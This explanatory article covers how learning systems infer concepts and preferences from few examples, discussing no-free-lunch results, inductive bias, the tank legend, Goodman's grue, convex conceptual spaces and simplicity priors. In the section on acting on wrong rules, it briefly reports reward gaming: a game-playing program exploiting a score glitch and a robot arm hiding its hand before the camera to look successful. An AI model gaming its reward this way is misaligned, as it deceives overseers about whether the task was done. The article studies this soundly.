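# How learning systems infer human preferences and task concepts from limited feedback

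## Why a few examples leave many rules open

Concept learning and preference learning are branches of machine learning in which a system infers what a person means or wants from a limited number of examples. Someone might label a few dozen photographs as showing or not showing a screwdriver, or tidy a room while a robot records the movements. The system must then handle new photographs and rooms. The examples alone never determine how it should do this, because any small set of examples fits an enormous number of rules, most of which would seem absurd to the person.

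Writing down a rule instead of giving examples is hard for "screwdriver" and much harder for the things people care about. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, argues that human values are too complex and too dependent on context to specify directly. A system will have to learn them from experience, which will not settle every case it meets.

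### What a learner has to infer

A task concept is the category or rule that a person has in mind when giving examples of a task, such as "screwdriver" or "tidy room". Its extension is the full set of cases to which it applies, including cases nobody has labelled. The learner is given neither, so it works with hypotheses, which are candidate rules that might explain the examples. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* summarises a mathematical treatment in which a hypothesis is a function that takes a case and returns a label, or a probability that the label applies. Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits several hypotheses that make different predictions about new cases.

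Preferences differ from task concepts. A person can know what a tidy room is and not want one, or want one less than a free afternoon. Preferences rank outcomes and determine how much of one thing a person would give up for another, so researchers usually write them as a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. The evidence for preferences is also harder to interpret. A book on the floor may mean that its owner doesn't mind the mess or that the owner forgot the book, and a learner can't tell which without assuming something about how what people want affects what they do.

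People give learners several kinds of feedback:

- Labels sort single cases: this room is tidy, that one is not.
- Demonstrations show someone doing the task. A person who puts three books on a shelf may be following the rule "books go on shelves" or the rule "nothing stays on the floor", and the learner sees the same movements either way.
- Comparisons put two outcomes side by side and record which one the person prefers. Five rooms have 120 possible rankings without ties. Learning that room A beats room B removes 60 of them, and of the 60 that remain, 30 put room C above room D and 30 put it below.
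- Written instructions name the concept in words. "Tidy the room" brings in whatever the learner already associates with tidiness, but it leaves open whether last week's newspapers are rubbish.

### Counting the rules that fit

If objects are described by four yes-or-no features, such as whether an object has a handle, is made of metal, fits in one hand and has a flat tip, there are 2^4 = 16 possible objects. An extension puts each object either inside or outside the concept, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible extensions.

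If a person labels six of the sixteen objects, ten choices remain open, so 2^10 = 1,024 extensions still fit. For each of these that includes a given unlabelled object, there is another that differs only in excluding it and fits the labels equally well. So 512 of the extensions include the object and 512 exclude it, and the six labels provide no evidence about it. A seventh label reduces the total to 512 extensions, which again split evenly, 256 to 256, over each of the nine remaining objects. Only one extension is left once the person has labelled all sixteen objects, when there are none left to predict.

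*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any unobserved input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible answer.

A prior is the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the examples. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner with a uniform prior, which gives every hypothesis the same probability, ends up believing equally in every function that fits the examples, so its prediction for each new case stays at chance. Testing on examples held back from training does not help either. Suppose the learner in the sixteen-object case sees only four of the six labels, picks at random among the 4,096 extensions that fit them, and keeps a pick only if it also gets the other two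 labels right. The picks that pass come from the same 1,024 extensions that fit all six labels, and those extensions still split evenly on each of the other ten objects.

Experience with earlier problems cannot supply the missing preference among hypotheses if every sequence of problems counts equally. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with the same arithmetic, treating each whole problem as one data point. The problems solved so far then do not favour any answer to the next. They also give a toy model of evolution, in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if its answer for that day's input is correct. If the first population is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

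### No free lunch, and the need for bias

The count illustrates a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises them as showing that every learner has the same accuracy on unseen examples, 50%, when averaged over all possible two-way classification problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain why using eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, which differ in temperature, colour and smell, each with two possible values. If a taster has tried six, there are four ways the last two could turn out. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. A learner that predicts the opposite of every pattern it has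 seen therefore does as well on this average as one that continues the pattern.

Wolpert's average gives every possible labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that he never justified this assumption. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weighting, namely that any method whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another such method does well. Goldblum and colleagues also object to the equal weighting, on empirical grounds. Real datasets share a great deal of structure, and a learner whose biases match that structure can do well on many problems.

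Both replies seem right, and they explain why learning works as often as it does. They help less with getting a system to learn the concept a particular person has in mind, because two hypotheses can both be orderly and fit a structured world even though the person meant only one of them.

So the learner needs something beyond the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalise. Gordon and Desjardins, in a survey of the subject, quote his definition of bias: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A learner that adds nothing to the examples can only list them, and a list makes no prediction about a new case. In the sixteen-object world, a learner that took a majority vote over all the extensions that fit would get a tie on every unlabelled object. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025)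 lists some of the biases Mitchell thought useful, including knowledge of the domain, knowledge of where the training data came from and a preference for simplicity. It also notes that he used the word in a narrow sense. A bias here is any preference among hypotheses that fit, and a preference that follows real differences between them may be fair by other standards.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes hard biases from soft ones. A hard bias removes hypotheses. If the learner in the sixteen-object world considers only rules of the form "has this feature" or "lacks this feature", it starts with eight hypotheses instead of 65,536, and six labels will usually leave at most one. However, a person cannot teach this learner a concept that involves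 two features. A soft bias keeps every hypothesis but gives some more weight than others, as a non-uniform prior does, so enough evidence can still overturn the learner's initial preference.

A learner needs a bias towards some rules over others, and the data don't determine which bias to use. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, which wraps round after 18 as a clock does after 12. In the three observations, 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Almost anyone would guess that every number goes to itself, so that 0 goes to 0. The rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the observations just as well but sends 0 to 9. A standard approach in statistical theory is to choose from a small family of rules. The straight-line family that contains the natural guess has 361 members, but so does a family of cubic rules built around the other rule, so family size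 gives no reason to prefer the natural guess. Why one rule seems more natural than the other is an old philosophical question, best known through Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue".

### The tank story

The standard illustration in artificial intelligence is a story about tanks. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US army trained an early neural network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. The network did well, even on photographs held back from training, but it failed completely on new photographs that the researchers took later. Someone finally noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell them apart by brightness.

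This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, found no primary source for it. The versions differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether they were photographed in sunshine. The story most likely began with a talk in the early 1960s at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, by his own later account, suggested from the audience that a network might only have distinguished bright pictures from dim ones, though nobody seems to have shown that it had.

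Similar failures do happen. The same essay quotes Thomas Dietterich, whose group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the classifier turned out to be using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman later produced the tank failure deliberately in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They fine-tuned a modern image model on bright pictures with tanks and dark pictures of empty forest. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but mixed up new ones in which the light varied. This company demonstration reported no error rates, so it shows that the failure is possible in a modern network but not how common it is. According to the essay on the legend, the failure is probably rare in ordinary practice, because engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images and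 start from networks that already respond to edges and shapes.

Whether or not the story is true, it shows that this kind of failure becomes visible when the training examples fit two rules and later cases fit only one. Here, one rule labels photographs by whether they contain a tank, and the other by brightness. The training set contained only tanks in sunshine and bare forest under cloud, so both rules gave the same answers. They would disagree about a tank under cloud or bare forest in sunshine. Brightness is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but is not part of what the person meant. The held-out photographs came from the same two days, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. It was revealed by a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system trained on and the cases it later meets. If the weather in every later photograph had followed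 the same pattern, nobody would have found the problem. A learner could also have noticed that its data included no tanks under cloud and asked about them.

People can disagree about whether a feature is spurious. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. They count the ink as spurious because the system would have to judge spots before any doctor had marked them. The essay on the tank legend is less sure, since ink records a doctor's concern, which is useful information wherever the ink will still be present. The answer depends on how the designers intend to use the system, and the photographs don't contain that information.

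D'Amour and colleagues also showed that a detail as small as the random seed may determine which rule a network learns. They trained sets of networks on the same data with the same method, changing only details such as the seed. The networks scored similarly on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them under changed conditions, in applications ranging from medical imaging to language.

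Larger models still had this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

### Why acting on a wrong rule costs more

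Suppose a system's hypothesis differs from the person's concept on one case in a thousand. If the system only sorts the cases it is given, it makes about one mistake per thousand ordinary cases. If it acts on the hypothesis, it searches for the case with the highest score and then brings that case about. When the misjudged case has the top score, the system produces it every time. Search makes this more likely than it sounds, because the high-scoring cases include every case that the hypothesis overrates, and a wider search finds more of them.

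Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to play a video game from its score. If it finds a glitch that yields a very high score, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game its designers cared about, and a more capable program is better at finding glitches. In a 2017 experiment, a robot arm trained on a model of human evaluations learned to hold its hand between the camera and the target, so that it only looked as if it had reached the goal. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that when the reward function is wrong, a better optimiser makes things worse and no amount of extra data will fix it. The claim about data is too strong for rewards that a system learns from feedback. Judgements from another camera angle would have distinguished a hand at the target from one in front of it. But someone has to think of collecting those judgements, and a random sample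 of ordinary arm movements might contain very few relevant cases.

A system's actions also change the cases it encounters later. Taylor and colleagues imagine an army that learns of the tank classifier and starts to disguise its tanks, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter. The usual guarantees of learning theory depend on later cases coming from the same source as the training cases, but here using the classifier changes that source.

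The essay on the tank legend argues that errors from biased data tend to limit themselves in a system that keeps learning, because each mistake supplies a new counterexample. This is reasonable where people notice mistakes and can undo them. But *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out that even continuous learning methods with a proven limit on their total number of errors can't control when those errors happen, and one may affect a decision that can't be reversed.

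## What makes a category natural or gerrymandered

A gerrymandered extension fits the examples but groups the remaining cases in a way that no person would find natural. Anyone who wants a learner to avoid such extensions needs to know why people find them unnatural. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this can't be explained by the evidence or by the grammar of a rule. Later writers have looked for an explanation in human habits, the senses, the structure of the world and the geometry of similarity.

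### The grue argument

Goodman's argument concerns someone who keeps a notebook on the colours of emeralds. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) presents, it has five steps:

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined before a certain time t is green.
2. Define a new word. An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
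3. Every emerald in the notebook is therefore grue as well as green. Beside each entry "this emerald is green" one could write "this emerald is grue", and both would be true.
4. Suppose that instances support a generalisation purely because of its form, so that seeing many As that are B supports "all As are B". The notebook then supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it supports "all emeralds are green".
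5. An emerald that nobody examines until after t is grue only if it is blue. The same notebook therefore supports, equally well, the prediction that the next emerald after t will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

If all emeralds were grue, the ones still in the ground at time t would have been blue all along, and no emerald would change colour. Similar categories can be defined using any other time or colour, so there are endlessly many rival predictions.

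Goodman rejected step 4. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but one man in a room being a third son gives no reason to think that all the men there are. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must come from the predicates. For a machine learner, t can be the end of training. The rule "has a tank in it if photographed before training ended, and is bright if photographed later" fits every training photograph, however many there are.

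Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are treated as basic. Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that only words free of references to particular times and places should count for induction, which would exclude "grue" if "green" and "blue" are basic. But suppose some people's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where a thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. They would have to define a thing as green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen, so their definition of "green" would mention a time. Because each language can define the other's words in the same way, no test based only on language can favour "green".

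A person needs a calendar to sort stones into grue and bleen, but not to sort them into green and blue. This breaks the symmetry between the two pairs of categories, but the difference comes from how human eyes work.

An account of natural categories has to exclude grue, but most people already agree that grue is gerrymandered. Whales and harm are harder cases. Whales swim and have fins, and people long counted them as fish. Linnaeus moved them to the mammals in 1758, yet in 1818 a New York jury decided, in a dispute over the inspection of fish oil, that a whale was a fish. "Harm" is a value term that covers a broken arm, a stolen wage and perhaps a broken promise, which have very little in common physically.

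### Entrenchment

Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none. He called a hypothesis projectible, meaning fit to extend to new cases, if it met two conditions. First, it must have supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases left to check. Second, every hypothesis that conflicts with it must be ruled out by one with better entrenched predicates.

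Goodman's entrenchment test excludes "grue", but only for people with our history of word use. It works less well for whales, because by 1758 sailors had been making predictions about "fish", including whales, for centuries, while "mammal" was a new word. Goodman allowed a new predicate to inherit entrenchment from related older ones, which gives "mammal" a chance but does not explain why it should have replaced "fish" as the category for whales. "Harm" is as entrenched as any word, but two readings of it that agree on every past case are equally entrenched, so the test can't determine which reading to apply when they disagree on a new case.

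A learning system built on this idea would prefer hypotheses stated in terms that people have used to make predictions. Training on human text already pushes a language model toward such hypotheses, because "green" is common in that text and "grue" rarely appears outside philosophy.

Critics object that a record of past use shows only a habit and gives no reason to expect it to succeed. Goodman replied that no deeper justification exists, even for logic. People accept rules of deduction because the rules fit the inferences they find valid, and they drop some of those inferences because they break rules they trust. His reply is good enough for teaching a machine a human concept, where the human habit is the target, but it doesn't help where people have no habit yet.

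### Innate similarity

W. V. Quine, Goodman's colleague at Harvard, looked for the difference in something more basic than language. In his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), he argued that people are born with standards of similarity, without which nobody could learn a first word. To a child, two green things look alike, but a green thing and a blue thing don't look alike just because someone examined them on different dates. Evolution explains why these standards work fairly well, since creatures that grouped things badly tended to die young.

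Our innate sense of similarity groups whales with fish, a classification that biologists rejected. Quine accepted this and held that science gradually replaces inborn similarity with better standards. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. People innately see some harms as similar, such as those that make people cry out, but fraud looks like an honest sale unless one knows what the seller knew.

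A designer who followed Quine would collect human judgements of which things are alike and make the learner's measure of similarity match them. The learner would then generalise from a labelled case to similar cases.

A serious objection to the appeal to evolution is that, before time t, grouping things by grue would have helped creatures survive just as well as grouping them by green. Ebtekar and colleagues' toy model of evolution illustrates the same problem. Quine replied that he was using science to explain induction, not to justify it from outside. Like Goodman, he concedes that the standard is ours and claims no more for it.

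### Natural properties

David Lewis wanted the difference between natural and gerrymandered categories not to depend on people. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) includes unnaturalness among the possible problems with "grue", and Lewis gave that idea its best-known form in a 1983 essay. He held that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. In his view, things that share these properties really are alike, and the properties determine what things can cause. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This resembles a preference for short descriptions, except that Lewis specifies the language in which to write them.

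The symmetry between the two languages then stops mattering, because one of them fits the world better. "Grue" needs definitions of green and of blue plus a clause about examination. But green is not a very natural category either. Many different mixtures of wavelengths look the same green to people, because the eye has only three kinds of colour receptor, and a physicist with other eyes might see no reason to group them. Whales belong with the other mammals, with which they share ancestry, lungs and milk. But removing them from the fish doesn't leave a natural group, since a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. A definition of harm in terms of mass and charge would be hopelessly long, and many short definitions would fit the same examples.

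A system that followed Lewis would look for the properties that explain its observations and build its concepts from them. But nobody can give the system a list of these properties, and a learner that started with grue among its basic properties would describe its discoveries in terms of grue. One reply is that the world provides evidence of which properties belong on the list. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) suggest in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that natural concepts may reflect independent physical mechanisms whose effects everyone can see. The same idea underlies natural abstractions, which are categories that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. This reply is reasonable for concepts like stones and animals, but much weaker for harm.

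### Convex regions of a similarity space

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a theory of conceptual spaces, in which each thing is a point, similar things are close together, and the axes are qualities such as hue, weight or pitch. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, he groups these qualities into domains such as colour, shape and force, each with its own geometry. He proposes that natural concepts occupy convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points x and y, which consists of every point wx + (1−w)y for w between 0 and 1.

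Colour is the best-studied example of the proposal that natural categories are convex. Researchers use a three-dimensional space called CIELab, in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. If green is convex and two shades both count as green, every shade on the line between them should too. A word for "red or green" would not be convex, since muddy yellows and browns lie in between. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) cites Gerhard Jäger's 2010 analysis of colour words across many languages, which supported the proposal. A learner that stores one typical example of each category and assigns every new case to the nearest one will also form convex categories.

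Convex categories are easier for networks to learn, at least in colour. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik divided CIELab space into seven artificial colour categories in many different ways. They scored each category's convexity by dividing its size by the size of the smallest convex region that contains it, so a perfectly convex category scores 1. Networks trained on the more convex systems labelled unseen colours more accurately. The evidence from humans is weaker. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* describes experiments in which adults and baboons learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones. It also describes a large 2026 study of adults in which "between 3 and 6" proved easier to learn than "an even number" only when the researchers accounted for differences in learning strategy.

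Grue fails the test in a space where one axis is hue, with green from 0 to 10 and blue from 10 to 20, and the other is the time of first examination. A stone of hue 5 first examined a year before t is grue, and so is a stone of hue 15 first examined three years after t. A stone two-fifths of the way from the first to the second has hue 9 and is first examined about seven months after t. It is not grue, because a green stone is grue only if it is first examined before t. Green passes the test because it covers the same range of hues at every date.

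Whales lie among the fish in a space of body shapes and habitats, and among the mammals in a space that includes breathing, blood temperature and milk. Each grouping could be convex in its own space.

Whether harm forms a natural category depends largely on the axes used to describe it. *From Actions to Effects* uses the sentence "Victoria hit Oscar" to show how a convex region of forces can map onto a convex region of pains, so that typical blows have similar results. Many harms do not work like this. Too little or too much of a drug can harm a patient, while a dose halfway between can cure them, so the harmful doses do not form a convex region. These doses might form one on an axis that measured how much worse off the patient is, but a learner would already need to understand harm to draw that axis.

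On this account, the designer must place cases in a space that matches human similarity and have the learner fill in the region between its positive examples. Goodman's symmetry objection then applies to the choice of space. A grue speaker could use a hue scale on which green and blue trade places at t, and in that space grue is an unbroken strip while green is split in two. Tětková and colleagues prove that rotating, shifting or evenly stretching a space preserves convexity, but their proof doesn't cover cutting the space and swapping the pieces. The same worry arises in ordinary cases. *What Homophones Say about Words* observes that a Ferrari is closer to a Volkswagen than to a diamond until one starts thinking about price.

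One answer is that some dimensions are privileged, in that people attend to them by default and infants may be biased towards them. The difference between living and lifeless things is a likely example. This answer is convincing for colour, because experiments on human vision fix the space in advance, but nobody has measured a comparable space for harm.

### Are categories convex inside neural networks?

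Tětková and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a network's representation, the internal features it uses to encode a case. They examined models for images, speech, text, wrist movements and photographs of blood cells. For one measure, they took pairs of points that a network assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and counted how many of those the rest of the network also assigned to that class. For the other, they linked each case to its ten nearest neighbours and checked whether the shortest path between two members of a class stayed within that class.

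Scores on both measures were well above what random labels would produce, and they generally rose after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. The network tended to recognise a class better after fine-tuning if the class had been more convex beforehand, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.24. By the 2023 figures, this link accounts for only about 5% of the variation between classes, though the study's leader calls it "a powerful insight" in Jensen (2025), *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university news report on the version in *Nature Communications*.

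The measurements are also weaker evidence of naturalness than they may seem. The regions measured are those the network assigns to a class, whether or not a person would agree. Tětková and colleagues prove that in the last layer of a standard classifier these regions are always convex in the straight-line sense, whatever the classes are, so a network trained to sort stones into grue and bleen would have a convex region for grue in that layer. Only convexity in earlier layers, which the labels shape less directly, could be evidence that a category is natural to the network.

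Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) compared convexity with human judgement in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, using six vision models and a large set of human answers about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Fine-tuning raised convexity in the last layer by an average of 26.9 percentage points, but raised agreement with people by an average of only 0.58 points, with changes ranging from a fall of 7.4 to a rise of 10. Adjusting the original models' representations to fit the human answers instead raised agreement in the last layer by 13.7 points and convexity by 3.1. Making a network's categories more convex therefore does not reliably bring its measure of similarity closer to people's.

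*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) tested a category closer to value terms, hate speech, though it measured the separation between categories, not their convexity. The study gave sentences to two language models and divided the distance between classes by the distance within them, so a score of 1.0 means no separation. Computer science and Shakespeare scored about 1.4 in one model and 1.5 in the other, while hate speech and other tweets scored 1.01 in both. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hateful and harmless tweets came from one collection and shared a style, whereas computer science and Shakespeare differ in almost every way. The results show that hate speech did not form a distinct cluster, but with 100 sentences per class and one averaged representation per sentence, they cannot rule out a boundary that a trained classifier would find.

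### Categories that depend on what people want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Magical Categories* (2008) that we should expect this of value terms. He was answering the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that simple machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky predicted that a machine with those values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent system would recognise expressions better than any person and would not be fooled.

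Yudkowsky's answer depends on what the training data contain. Suppose they include labeled pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. A rule that counts a molecular smiley face as a smile and a rule that doesn't could both fit every label. He argues that people immediately reject the molecular face because they know what the machine is for. Someone sorting artworks would readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. The boundary of "smile" therefore depends on the purpose of the classification, which the pictures don't show.

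He calls such categories unnatural, meaning that their boundaries depend sensitively on complicated human values. To a learner without those values, the human boundary could look as arbitrary as grue does to us. His strongest example is Terri Schiavo, an American whose severe brain damage led to a long dispute over whether to end her life support. A system trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not learn whether ending it was murder. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that people weighed in her case would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures.

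Hibbard's objection is stronger now than it was then. A language model trained on human writing, which includes many discussions of smiles, statues and happiness, would very likely answer that the molecular face is not what he meant. But in his proposal the early recogniser determines the later machine's values, so the later machine could understand the mistake and still pursue what the recogniser rewards. Nor can any amount of training on human writing settle a case like Schiavo's if the people who wrote the text had not settled it.

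*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* makes a different objection, to the idea that a boundary is arbitrary if it depends on values. A person's values may determine which facts they want to predict, but not how well a category predicts those facts. On this view, the 1818 jury and Linnaeus can be read as grouping whales for different purposes. A learner with quite different interests could then work out a human category if it knew what people used the category to predict. This seems right about "whale", and it narrows what the learner has to discover. It helps less with "harm", because people use that word to decide what to forbid as well as to predict what will happen.

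People also disagree with each other about whether a drug that produces contentment produces happiness, and trained annotators often disagree about which tweets are hateful. Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, since he expects people to need moral argument to classify new cases. But in some of those cases, there is no agreed human boundary for a learner to find.

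## Preferring the simplest rule

People who reject "grue" often complain that it is needlessly complicated. This preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, is also an inductive bias. It has a well-developed mathematical theory, which measures a rule's simplicity by the number of symbols needed to state it.

### Description length

The description length of a rule is the number of bits in the shortest statement of it in some fixed language, usually a programming language. The simplicity prior gives a rule of L bits the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Someone who wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit would produce any particular L-bit program with that probability. If no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

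*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies this prior to a toy collection of 177,591 programs that write out strings of symbols. A program that writes 1 forever is 3.58 bits long and gets about 10% of the total weight. (The length is a fraction because choosing one of three symbols takes log2 3 bits, or about 1.58.) A program that repeats the block 01 is 6.17 bits long and gets 1.7%. A program that looks up each symbol in a table, using the previous two symbols, is 20.43 bits long and gets less than a millionth. There are 177,147 programs of this last kind, the longest in the collection, so a uniform prior would give them more than 99% of the weight in total, while the simplicity prior gives them about 15%.

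Examples remove the rules they contradict and leave the relative weights of the others unchanged. A learner whose prior gives shorter rules more weight therefore favours the shortest rules that fit the examples, and avoids the ties that keep a learner with a uniform prior at chance.

### How much the language matters

Description length depends on the language, so "grue" is a shorter rule than "green" for Goodman's imagined speakers of "grue" and "bleen". The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached independently in the 1960s, limits this effect. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every rule,

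length in A ≤ length in B + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that reads and runs any program in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for the rule gives an A program for the same rule. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on the rule. An interpreter for A written in B gives a similar limit in the other direction.

With unlimited data, the constant matters little. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a learner that predicts a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes by averaging the predictions of many rules, weighting each by its prior and its record so far. The learner's loss on each outcome is −log2 of the probability it gave to the true outcome. Its total loss exceeds any one rule's by at most −log2 of that rule's prior weight, which is L for a rule of L bits. Suppose a 40-bit rule predicts every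 outcome correctly. The learner loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true outcome a probability of one half or less, so it can do this at most 40 times, however long the sequence. If the same rule takes 1,000 more bits in another language, the limit is 1,040, which is still negligible over a million outcomes.

With few examples, the constant c can determine which rule the learner picks. Suppose a person labels 30 photographs. A rule that lists the 30 labels and answers "no" to everything else takes 30 bits plus a small overhead. If the intended rule takes 20 bits, the learner picks it over the list. If it takes 1,020 bits in the learner's language, the learner picks the list and has learned nothing about the next photograph. The theorem allows this because c can be any size, and an interpreter for a practical language can easily take thousands of bits.

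Even a small constant matters if the rules agree on all the evidence. Defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen" might take only 25 bits, but that favors "grue" by odds of 2^25, or about 34 million, to one. No emerald examined before t can reduce these odds. More data make the choice of language harmless only if they include cases on which the rules disagree.

No real system can use the full prior. Sterkenburg presents a version of Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next outcome to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Practical work therefore relies on substitutes for description length, such as how far a standard method can compress a string. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security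 Institute, lists finding a simplicity prior that real systems could compute efficiently among the questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

### The price of an exception

In a variant of the tank story, the training photographs show two types of tank, one always in sunshine and the other always under cloud. Both "brightness" and "tank type" are rules that fit every photograph. If brightness takes 12 bits in the learner's language and tank type takes 40, the odds favor brightness by 2^28 to one, or about 268 million to one. Another thousand photographs from the same two days would not change these odds.

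Suppose someone adds a photograph of the sunshine type under cloud. It contradicts the brightness rule, but not the rule "brightness, except for this photograph". Suppose also that stating an exception takes 20 bits, enough to pick out one photograph from about a million. The patched rule then takes 32 bits, which is still shorter than the tank type rule. A second exception brings it to 52 bits, making the tank type rule shorter.

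| Exceptions | Brightness with exceptions | Tank type | Favoured rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 bits | 40 bits | brightness, by 2^28 to 1 |
| 1 | 32 bits | 40 bits | brightness, by 2^8 (256) to 1 |
| 2 | 52 bits | 40 bits | tank type, by 2^12 (4,096) to 1 |

In general, the learner prefers a simple wrong rule as long as encoding its exceptions takes fewer bits than the intended rule's extra length. Here the intended rule is 28 bits longer and each exception takes 20 bits, so the learner still prefers the brightness rule after one counterexample but not after two. If the intended rule were 1,000 bits longer, the person would need to give 51 counterexamples.

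These counterexamples also have to differ from each other. If fifty photographs that contradict the brightness rule all come from one snowy field, the single exception "except in snow" could cover them. Two photographs from unrelated places would weaken the rule more. Until the learner comes to prefer the tank-type rule, it still classifies every other photograph by brightness. A person who had added one clear counterexample would probably expect the learner to drop brightness altogether, but some labels are mistakes, and a learner that gave up a good rule at the first exception would often be wrong.

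Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, extend this calculation to rules that predict imperfectly. They score a rule by its own length plus the bits needed to record the labels with the rule's help. The second part grows with the number of examples. If brightness predicts the tank type correctly 99% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.08 bits per photograph on average. The tank-type rule is 28 bits longer, so its total becomes smaller than the brightness rule's after about 350 photographs, three or four of which will be counterexamples. If brightness is right 90% of the time, about 60 photographs are enough. If brightness is always right in training, its total stays smaller however many photographs there are.

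### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

Nobody designs ordinary neural networks to minimise description length, but they seem to be biased towards simple functions anyway. Three claims about this bias are easy to confuse: that networks favour simple functions, that simple functions often generalise well, and that the simplest function is the one a person meant. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

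In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the bias directly in a small network. The network took seven yes-or-no values and gave a yes-or-no answer, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions from inputs to answers. They set the network's parameters at random 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function each setting produced. They used the share of settings that produced a function as the network's prior for that function. They estimated each function's complexity by writing its 128 answers as a string and applying a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression.

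The prior fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the estimated complexity, much like the simplicity prior. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a random setting of the parameters is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were then still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the huge number of complex ones.

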